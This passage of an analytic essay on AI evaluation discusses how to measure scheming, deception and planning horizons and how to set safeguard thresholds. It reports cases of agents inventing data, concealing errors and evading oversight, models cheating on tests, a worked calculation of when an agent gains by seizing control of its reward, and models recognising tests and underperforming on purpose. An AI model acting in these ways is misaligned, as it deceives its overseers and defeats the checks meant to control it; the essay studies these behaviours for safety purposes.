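Summerfield and colleagues also argue that researchers rarely state what would count as evidence against scheming, and that they describe models as "willing" or "pretending" when simpler explanations remain possible. For example, a model that does not mention an unethical request in an audit may not have classified the request as unethical. Summerfield and colleagues compare language models to actors, whose behaviour on stage reveals little about what they would do at home.

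Some of the criticised researchers had already limited their claims. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that the study in which a model hid its insider trading presented the case only as proof that such behaviour could occur. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) defend the use of examples more strongly, arguing that the field needs more credible and compelling examples. They offered a public bounty for reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. Such strict selection makes each case more trustworthy, but the nine awards do not show how often agents misbehave.

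Ward and colleagues proposed their behavioural definition of intention partly so that researchers could make testable claims in mentalistic language. Under this definition, "The model intended the user to call an ambulance" means only that the model changes its advice when an ambulance is already coming. Summerfield and colleagues could still object that the same model might have different intentions when playing a different character. That is a good reason to limit a finding of intention to a model in a particular setting, as Højmark and colleagues do with reward-seeking.

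Højmark and colleagues' experiment also meets most of the demands about method, with opposite conditions, a control party, hundreds of runs and a trial on models with known aims. The tests with quotation marks even provide the harmless story that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and the late checkpoint followed the grader in those tests too. The criticism was fair to much of the work it covered, but it applies less strongly to this newer study.

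### What case reports can add

Controlled experiments cover only situations that researchers thought to create. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new evaluations before restoring limited access.

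Two months later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would investigate and disclose such behaviour, and came with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that agents invented data, put files on the open web without authorisation and concealed errors. All six cases arose during development. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself that encouraged deception. In another, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases Involving Deception* (Free Press Journal) reports that some of the cases also involved attempts to evade human oversight.

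A well-documented case proves that a behaviour can occur in real work without a researcher's scenario to provoke it, which partly answers the objection that tests are contrived. It cannot show how often the behaviour occurs, because that also depends on the total number of tasks. Six cases in a thousand tasks would be a far higher rate than six in a hundred million. The number of published cases also depends on how hard a developer looks and what it chooses to disclose, so a developer that monitors its models closely may appear to have the worst ones.

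A case report also does not settle whether a system deceived anyone. Suppose an agent fills a gap in a table with invented figures. It may have intended the reader to accept them, or it may have produced plausible numbers without distinguishing them from real ones, which would be an honest error. To find out, a developer could return the agent to the same point in the task and change one thing, such as telling it that the reader will accept an incomplete table. If the agent then leaves the gap, getting the table accepted was probably part of its reason for inventing the figures. The developer could also check whether the agent relies on those figures in its own later calculations. Case reports are most useful as a source of experiments like these.

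### Capability or propensity

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a propensity, and their formula divides out ability as far as possible. MEG combines propensity and ability, because both make behaviour easier to predict from a goal. Tests for intention and deception mainly show what a system tends to do in the situation tested, although one successful deception also proves that the system was capable of it. The contrastive experiment measures a propensity almost by design, because the early and late checkpoints could both break a promise but differed in when they did.

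A low score on tests for deceptive behaviour does not show that a model is below a capability threshold. A model that deceives no one in a hundred test situations may be unable to deceive, or it may have had no reason to. Google treats models below its capability levels as acceptable on the basis that they lack the capability, which these scores cannot establish.

The definitions can still support a capability test if the evaluator supplies the goal. An evaluator could tell a model to make an informed opponent believe something false, then count how often all three conditions for deception hold. Such a test fits Anthropic's threshold, which concerns capability. Some of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues criticised are also useful for this purpose. If a model gives wrong answers on request, that is good evidence that it can hide its abilities, but little evidence that it tends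 to.

Capability and propensity are harder to separate in practice, because an unwanted propensity can spoil a capability test. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated so often that discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider the resulting capability measurements robust.

Scores for propensity are better suited to a later stage, when a developer has found that a model has a dangerous ability and has to decide whether its safeguards are enough. At that stage, the change in the contrastive gap between checkpoints is more trustworthy than the size of the gap at any one checkpoint, because differences between the invented documents can bias a single gap but not the change. Højmark and colleagues suggest tracking the gap during training as an early warning. A developer could treat a sharp rise in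 the gap as a reason to reassess its safeguards even if the model had gained no new abilities.

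## Planning horizon as a criterion

A system's planning horizon is how far ahead consequences still affect what it does now. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish today's task has a shorter horizon, and is easier to catch, than one that behaves well for months until its overseers relax. The EU's Code of Practice already lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities developers should consider. A planning horizon also looks easier to turn into a threshold than deception does, because it can be measured in hours or moves.

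People use "planning horizon" for three different quantities. The task time horizon is the length of task a system can finish, measured by how long the task takes a person. Look-ahead depth is the number of moves the system considers before choosing one. Patience is the weight it gives to later payoffs. Economists write patience as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff one step away is weighted by δ, and a payoff two steps away by δ².

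Look-ahead is easy to confuse with patience. Suppose an agent can take 5 points now or choose a route that gives nothing until it yields 20 points two steps later.

| Agent | Moves it looks ahead | δ | Choice if the later prize is 20 | Choice if the later prize is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 1 | 0.9 | Takes the 5 | Takes the 5 |
| Impatient | 3 | 0.4 | Takes the 5 | Waits |
| Far-sighted and patient | 3 | 0.9 | Waits | Waits |

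The impatient agent sees the prize of 20 but values it at 20 × 0.4² = 3.2. An evaluator who tried only that prize could not tell this agent from the short-sighted one. A large enough prize would separate them, because it would change the impatient agent's choice, while the short-sighted agent never sees the prize, however large. Neither look-ahead nor patience determines how long a task the agent can finish. Writing a compiler might take a person a month, but an agent could do much of it by fixing one failed test at a time.

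### How long a task a system can finish

METR introduced the task time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its staff pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then try the same tasks, six times each in the current procedure, and METR fits a logistic curve to their results. One way to write the curve is

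p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of h if b = 1.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. A system with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third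 and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates are least certain for the most capable models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test suite contained few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 took eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

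In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

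Independent checks support the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, that gives a range of 17 to 92 hours. At the current rate of progress, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so two careful laboratories could disagree by that long about when a model crossed a fixed cut-off.

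Equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's assumption of a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. For AI agents, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

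### Real research tasks

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Much real work is less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) provides a second measure, based on the work its researchers give to coding agents. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks without human intervention when the task would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

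OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. The condition "without human intervention" would also exclude many of the successful tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

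These results can be roughly converted to METR's scale by taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours to represent the two bands. A logistic curve through the October rates then crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Two points are too few to test whether the curve fits, and the 80% figure is extrapolated well beyond them. However, that figure matches the adjusted 16 minutes that Faisal attributes to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, alongside nine minutes for Google.

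Naam compares these with the 80% horizons that METR's chart would imply, which are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and six hours for Google (41 times longer). Part of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because METR did not measure the longer horizons. Naam predicted them from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Critics have also objected that some of the researchers' tasks may be impossible, which would lower the success rate however able the agents were. But it is hard to explain all of a more than thirtyfold gap this way, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

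METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long plan to get round an overseer probably depends on this kind of judgment, since the planner can't run a program to check how a person will react. A one-week horizon on software is therefore weak evidence of a one-week horizon for subterfuge.

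A threshold would also have to specify the success rate. For ordinary work, a 50% horizon is informative because a person can discard the failures. A saboteur who is caught may not get a second chance, so a horizon at 80% or higher would be more relevant to loss of control. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks.

### How many moves a system looks ahead

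A strong move in a board game may come from working out the next five turns or from recognising a familiar pattern, so researchers who want to estimate planning depth need a model of how people search for moves.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of how people play a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The model scores each position by adding up features, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. It then explores the most promising continuations and drops the weak ones. It sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. The researchers adjusted the model's settings to best predict each person's moves, then calculated how deep the fitted model searched.

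Stronger players searched deeper, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. The model also predicted response times and eye movements, which makes it more plausible that the fitted depth corresponds to something people do. But the depth is still inferred from one model of search. A model with richer features, fitted to the same moves, could produce a smaller depth, because better pattern recognition would account for some of what the original model explains by search.

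A conventional chess program can print the positions it examined, so researchers can read its search depth directly. Depth is harder to measure in a neural network, which can pick a move in a single pass with no explicit search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network inside the chess program Leela. In selected positions, a simple classifier that read the network's internal activations could identify the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. When the researchers altered activations tied to the squares of those future moves, the network became worse at choosing its current move. The second result is more important because a network might store information about future moves without using it.

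*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports something similar, on a smaller scale, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model already had candidate words for the line's ending active, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This shows that the model, which produces one word at a time, plans several words ahead in some cases, but it doesn't show how far ahead the model can plan.

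Language models can also look further ahead by writing out their plans than they can in a single pass. How much they can plan without writing matters for oversight, because monitors often read a model's reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach one hour in a little over four years. The measure is again a task length, so it bounds how much hidden planning a model can do but does not show how many moves ahead the model can plan.

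Moves are hard to count outside board games. For a language model, a move could be a word, a message or a whole programming session. For safety purposes, a model that looks ten words ahead to find a rhyme isn't planning further than one that considers a supervisor's next two emails. A threshold on look-ahead depth would need to specify both the setting and the unit.

### How much weight a system gives the future

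Discounting has an exact link to strategy because cooperation between self-interested agents often depends on how much they discount future rewards. Suppose an agent earns R in every round while it cooperates with a partner. If it defects, it earns T once, and the partner then punishes it permanently, leaving it with P in every later round, where T > R > P.

Cooperating for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

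R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ δ* = (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what the agent gains by defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus what the agent loses to punishment in each later round. The agent therefore needs more patience to keep cooperating when the gain is larger, and less when the punishment is harsher.

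For the two firms that restrict their output, T is 1,139.1, R is 1,012.5 and P is 900, so δ* = 126.6/239.1, or about 0.53. A firm that values next week's profit at 60% of this week's would keep the agreement, and one that values it at 50% would break it. If the punishment lasts only two weeks, a firm would keep the agreement only if 112.5(δ + δ²) ≥ 126.6, which requires δ to be at least 0.67.

Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *After Cooperation Is Learned* that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves δ* unchanged, since the number cancels. They used this to study agents that kept training after they had learned to cooperate. In some versions, the part of the network that estimates future rewards could alter features that the part choosing actions also used. Those agents were more likely to stop cooperating when the payoffs were multiplied by larger numbers,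 although the game still rewarded the same behaviour. Cooperation can therefore collapse because of how a system learns, without any change in its incentives.

### A test of patience

An evaluator can't set a language model's discount factor δ directly, but can vary the chance that the game continues. If the game continues after each round with probability c, a payoff in the next round is worth, on average, c times the same payoff now. If the agent also discounts each round by its own factor d, its effective δ is c × d.

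The system plays one firm, and a program plays the other. The program produces 22.5 until the system produces more than that, and 30 in every round after that. The evaluator explains this rule to the system, runs many games at each of several values of c, and records how often the system produces 22.5 in the first round. A logistic curve fitted to those results gives the value of c at which the system switches to cooperating. A switch at c = 0.53 means the system gives later profits their full weight (d = 1), and a switch at 0.6 means d is 0.53/0.6, or about 0.88. A system that still cooperates at c = 0.3 can't be following this calculation, because d would have to exceed 1. It may be cooperating out of habit or because it objects to cheating.

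The programmed partner is necessary. When δ is above δ*, two free agents can sustain cooperation, but both producing 30 every week is also an equilibrium. An agent that expects its rival to produce 30 should do the same, however patient it is, so its failure to cooperate with another free agent is only weak evidence that it is impatient.

Two controls would catch most misreadings. The first pairs the system with a partner that always produces 22.5. A profit-maximiser should then produce 33.75 at every value of c, and a system that produces less is not responding to the threat of retaliation. The second multiplies all the profits by ten, which should not change the switching point. Language models may well fail the second control, because rescaling payoffs has changed their cooperation substantially in other games.

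If the evaluator tells the system to maximise total profit over the whole game, d should be 1, and a switch near 0.53 shows that the system can weigh a future loss against a present gain. If the evaluator leaves the goal open, d reflects the system's own inclination. Reasoning back from an announced last round is a related but separate ability, because no round in this game is known to be the last.

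With these payoffs, however, the test covers only a short planning horizon. At c = 0.53 a game lasts 2.1 rounds on average, so a system could pass while giving little weight to anything beyond the next round. To detect greater patience, an evaluator has to choose payoffs that bring δ* close to 1. If T is 199, R is 100 and P is 99, δ* is 0.99, and cooperation is worthwhile only in games that last 100 rounds or more on average.

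Even a precise result is hard to convert into calendar time. At a discount factor of 0.88 per week, a payoff a year away is worth less than 0.2% of its full value. But a language model can play through a simulated week in seconds, and nobody has shown that a model which discounts simulated weeks in a game would discount real weeks the same way when working as an agent.

### A proposal to ban long-term planners

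In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) propose a law centred on the planning horizon. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. They are most concerned about reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods much better than people do. They argue that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

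Their argument assumes that such an agent will choose whatever plan best serves its goal. This is close to true by definition, but it may not describe the systems that developers produce. A model trained with rewards may acquire habits that happened to earn reward, rather than pursue reward itself. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues makes this objection weaker than it was in 2024, since later checkpoints of o3 increasingly sided with whatever they believed the grader wanted. But it did not test whether a checkpoint would give up reward on one task to gain more on later ones, which long-term planning would require.

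The next premise is that people stand between the agent and its goal. They can withhold its reward or switch it off, so a capable agent with the opportunity has a strong incentive to remove their control. The strength of this incentive depends on the odds of success as well as the planning horizon. Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day by complying and could earn 2 a day by controlling its own reward, but would first need ten days of preparation that earn nothing, and would get nothing more if it failed. With a 90% chance of success and a horizon of N days, rebelling is worth 1.8 × (N − 10) points and complying is worth N, so rebelling is worth more only if N is greater than 22.5. With a 50% chance or less, complying is worth more at any horizon. In this example, a long horizon can make slow preparation worthwhile, but good security can remove the incentive at any horizon by lowering the odds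 of success.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that testing can't solve the problem. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it, and a test that offers a real chance to escape human control would itself be dangerous. Tests are still useful because current models do misbehave in them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by cheating. But perfect behaviour from a more capable model would give little assurance, because the model may have recognised the test. Methods that change what a model believes through training, or that read its internal activations, might avoid the problem, but neither has a track record with systems as capable as those the proposal covers.

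From these premises, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law should act before such an agent exists and should depend on the resources used to build it, not on its test results, which the agent could manipulate. A regulator could also inspect some of the relevant facts directly. In reinforcement learning, for example, the training code contains the developer's settings for how long each training episode lasts and how heavily later rewards count.

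The main difficulty is where to draw the line. The definition doesn't specify how long a horizon must be to count as "long", and the horizon written in the code may differ from the one the system learns. An agent trained on one-day episodes may disregard anything after the day ends, but a day could be enough time to tamper with its own grader. A strict reading could also cover agents that developers train to finish week-long programming projects, which are already in commercial demand. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice contains anything close to such a ban.

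### A long job and a short lie

The length of an AI system's planning horizon does not show whether it behaves strategically. For example, a coding agent works for four days to translate a large program into another programming language, but it has a complete set of tests and deals with nobody. A purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier for only ten minutes, but in its second message it invents a cheaper offer from a rival, and the supplier gives in.

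| | Four-day coding job | Ten-minute negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Task length in human time | Weeks, perhaps | Minutes |
| Look-ahead needed | Possibly one repair at a time | Two or three messages |
| Patience needed | Enough to work for a result days away | Almost none |
| Needs a view of another agent | No | Yes |

A threshold on task length would flag the coding agent but not the negotiator. A threshold on look-ahead depth might also miss the negotiator, which only has to foresee that the supplier will believe the lie and lower the price. An agent that simply repeats a trick that worked in training would not need to foresee the supplier's response at all.

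Ranking the negotiators by patience could make the honest one appear more dangerous. Suppose the two sides meet every month, and an honest deal is worth 60 to the purchasing agent while a deal won by lying is worth 100. The supplier discovers each lie afterwards and from then on offers terms worth only 20. Then δ* is (100 − 60)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. An agent with a δ of 0.9 stays honest and one with a δ of 0.3 lies, so a rule that restricted patient agents would restrict the honest one. If the supplier never discovers the lie, both agents lie, however patient they are.

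The coding agent is a harder case than it first looks, because an agent that works for days usually has to deal with someone. A person reviews the result, and a monitor may read the logs. If the agent can't get a test to pass, it can change the test, and the reviewer may not notice. The agent then gains from predicting what the reviewer will check, as in the booking game, and each further day of work may bring more such chances. Task length therefore indicates how much opportunity a system has for subterfuge. To find out whether the agent would use that opportunity, an evaluator could run the same job twice, once with a reviewer who reads every change to the tests and once with one who reads none, and compare how often the agent alters them.

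## Turning test results into a threshold

A developer who ran the coding job with both reviewers would learn how much more often the agent alters tests when nobody reads its changes. The developer would then have to decide how large a difference should trigger stronger safeguards, and what to conclude if the agent behaved well only because it recognised the experiment.

### Three draft clauses

The following clauses are illustrations, one for each family of criteria, and none comes from a real policy. A game-theoretic clause could build on the best-response gap:

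> Stronger safeguards apply if a model, told to earn as much as it can, captures at least 80% of the strategic gain in 300 newly generated games against a published set of opponents.

The strategic gain is the difference between what the best response earns and what a player earns by treating the opponents' actions as equally likely. In the booking game, these are 3 points and 1 point, so the strategic gain is 2. A model that averages 2.5 points over many runs has gained 1.5 of those 2 points, or 75%.

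Other laboratories can measure the same quantity if the developer publishes the opponents, the prompts, the computing budget and the program that generates the games. The clause's cut-off and its link to harm are less well supported. Evaluators can estimate how much the score varies between sets of games, but nobody knows whether a model that captures 80% of the gain is more dangerous than one that captures 60%.

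A behavioural clause could count deceptions:

> Stronger safeguards apply if a model, told to get a forbidden change past a reviewer, deceives the reviewer in at least 6 of 300 trials.

A trial counts as a deception only if the reviewer approves the change because of a false statement that the model does not believe, and if the model stops making such statements when approval is certain anyway. Evaluators therefore need extra runs to establish what the model believes and why it made the statement. They can calculate the test's error rates in advance. A model with a true deception rate of 1% would reach 6 deceptions in about 8% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 4% would fall short of 6 in about 2%.

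This clause is the most closely linked to harm, because slipping a forbidden change past a reviewer is a small version of the sabotage that worries Anthropic. The procedure is harder to repeat because the result depends on the reviewer as well as the model. Laboratories would therefore have to share one reviewing program, and a model that fools the program might not fool a person.

A planning-horizon clause could be much shorter:

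> Stronger safeguards apply if a model's 50% task time horizon on software tasks is 40 hours or more.

METR already publishes a procedure for measuring a model's time horizon. But errors in the human completion times could shift the result by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the clause would often misclassify models near the cut-off. Time horizon is also only indirectly linked to harm, because a longer horizon gives a model more opportunities for subterfuge but doesn't show that it can use them.

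### Four systems under the three clauses

Nobody has run these tests, so the entries below are predictions based on how each system works. The poker program plays close to equilibrium. The price-matching rule charges whatever its rival charged last. The coding agent works for days on one program, and the general-purpose agent writes code, sends email and negotiates.

| System | Game clause | Deception clause | Horizon clause |
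|---|---|---|---|
| Poker program | No | No | No |
| Price-matching rule | No | No | No |
| Long-running coding agent | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |
| General-purpose agent | Probably | Probably, unless it refuses | Borderline |

The poker program fails the game clause because it can't play the other games. It might fail even at poker, since Timbers and colleagues found that a program that plays close to equilibrium can win much less from a weak opponent than it could. The program deceives people when it bluffs, so a clause about deceiving anyone in any setting would catch it. The draft clause doesn't, because the program can't write to a reviewer. That seems right, since the program is a threat only to other poker players.

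The price-matching rule does not trigger any of the three clauses, although it can do harm. If two shops immediately match each other's prices, neither can win customers by cutting its price, so prices can stay high. The rule does this without considering anyone's payoffs or planning ahead. It would score higher on a game clause that included repeated pricing games, at least against opponents who learn that price cuts don't pay. The result therefore depends on whether the generator produces single rounds or long-running markets.

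The horizon clause gives a definite answer for the coding agent because it measures the agent's usual work. The other two clauses concern how the agent treats opponents and reviewers, and a record of finished programs contains little evidence about either. The coding agent may also run on the same model as the general-purpose agent, but with only programming tools. An evaluator might therefore clear the coding agent on games but not clear the model if it were tested directly.

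The general-purpose agent probably meets the game clause, because recent models respond to other players' incentives. This isn't certain, since none of the six models in Foster's experiment followed the equilibrium. A capable agent might score zero on the deception clause by refusing to deceive the reviewer, which would be evidence about its propensities but not its capability. The horizon clause is borderline because the strongest agents can now finish about a working week of software work, which is almost exactly the cut-off.

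### What a clean record proves

Suppose evaluators run 300 trials of the deception test and see no deception. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

A rate just under 1% is not very reassuring for a system that many people use. At that rate, another 300 runs would produce at least one deception 95% of the time, and a company running a million similar jobs a day could have almost 10,000 deceptions a day. The calculation assumes 300 independent trials. If the trials were ten scenarios run 30 times each, and the model always behaved the same way within a scenario, the upper bound would be 26%.

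Developers usually have several tests and need a rule for combining them. Suppose three independent tests measure the same ability, and each wrongly flags 10% of systems below the threshold and misses 20% of those above it.

| Safeguards apply if | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test flags the system | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| At least two tests flag it | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three tests flag it | 0.1% | 48.8% |

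If a flag from any one of the three tests triggers the threshold, a safe system avoids a false alarm only by passing all three, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. A dangerous system goes undetected only if all three tests miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If all three must flag a system to trigger the threshold, they catch a dangerous one only 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time.

The best rule depends on how common dangerous systems are and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 systems tested are above the threshold. Triggering on any one test produces about 244 false alarms and 1 miss, while requiring two tests produces about 25 false alarms and 10 misses. The more sensitive rule is better only if a miss is at least 23 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that a miss is that much worse for a model that might undermine human control.

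The 0.8% figure, however, depends on the tests missing dangerous systems for unrelated reasons. Suppose that 10% of dangerous systems recognise all three tests and behave well in each, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each test still misses 20% of dangerous systems overall, but all three now miss about 10% of them. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that figure.

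The three draft clauses measure different abilities, so none of these rules suits them well. A threshold triggered by any one clause would put every strong coding agent under safeguards meant for subterfuge, while one that required all three would exempt a model that deceives well but can only complete short tasks.

### Warnings before the threshold

Google sets its alert thresholds below its critical levels to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The margin therefore has to cover both the progress expected by then and measurement error.

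For the 40-hour clause, suppose full assessments happen every six months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 3.2 between assessments. Allowing a further factor of 2.3 for measurement error means dividing the threshold by about 7.3, so the alert should be set at 5.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, would already have triggered it. With monthly assessments, the alert could be set at about 14 hours.

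Testing more often can make each test less thorough. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024, it said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped its fixed sixfold margin because it did not think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure.

Google's framework allows staff to respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, provided they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if the first threshold was badly placed, but it also makes it easy for a company under commercial pressure to avoid acting on the alert. Google could reduce the temptation by having someone outside the development team approve any such change.

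OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of acting early. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work covered. Partly because of the early signs, OpenAI also slowed its research by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some of the safeguards were already running when OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold.

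### A test that the system can recognise

Unlike a chemical in a laboratory, a strategic AI system might behave differently because it is being tested. It could recognise the test and behave well, or hide an ability that would lead to restrictions, so the strategic ability being measured can lower the score.

Suppose evaluators think a system is equally likely to be above or below a threshold. A system below it gets a low score 90% of the time, and a system above it gets a low score 20% of the time if it tries its best. The last column shows how likely the evaluators should think it is, after a low score, that the system is above the threshold.

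| Chance that a system above the threshold underperforms on purpose | Its chance of a low score | Chance that a low-scoring system is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 87.5% | 90% | 50% |

In the bottom row, a low score gives the evaluators no new information. If more capable systems are better at underperforming unnoticed, and have reason to do it, a low score becomes weaker evidence as capability grows. A high score remains much stronger evidence. Even in the middle row, a system above the threshold scores high 40% of the time and one below it only 10%, so a high score would raise the probability that the system is above the threshold from 50% to 80%.

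Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models read transcripts from a collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and answer questions about whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. The study covered models up to spring 2026, so it doesn't include the strongest current ones.

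Small differences between models' scores mean little here. Every model rated conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other models, so the choice of real conversations affected the scores. Questions that worked well for one model could also understate another's ability by up to 0.08, more than half the range between the best and worst models. Li and colleagues partly corrected for both problems.

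Some researchers ask models whether they are being tested, and treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one by itself. But this assumes the model answers honestly, and a model could give wrong answers to hide its awareness of tests.

Evaluators can also look for unprompted signs that a model recognises a test. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%, according to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite. However, a model's failure to mention a test is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add optional labels to its code only during tests. The model sometimes added the labels without mentioning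 a test in its reasoning. Reading a model's internal activations might reveal such cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six open models examined, but reading activations requires access that outside evaluators often lack.

The evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open models. These results may be compatible, because a model has more reason to change its behaviour when it is considering a covert action than when it is answering an ordinary question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting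 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A recognition score therefore can't be used directly as the first column of the table above.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. This was probably the right decision, but a threshold clause would need to specify what happens when a test gives no valid result. If that counted as a pass, models would benefit from recognising tests.

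### Looking for deliberate underperformance

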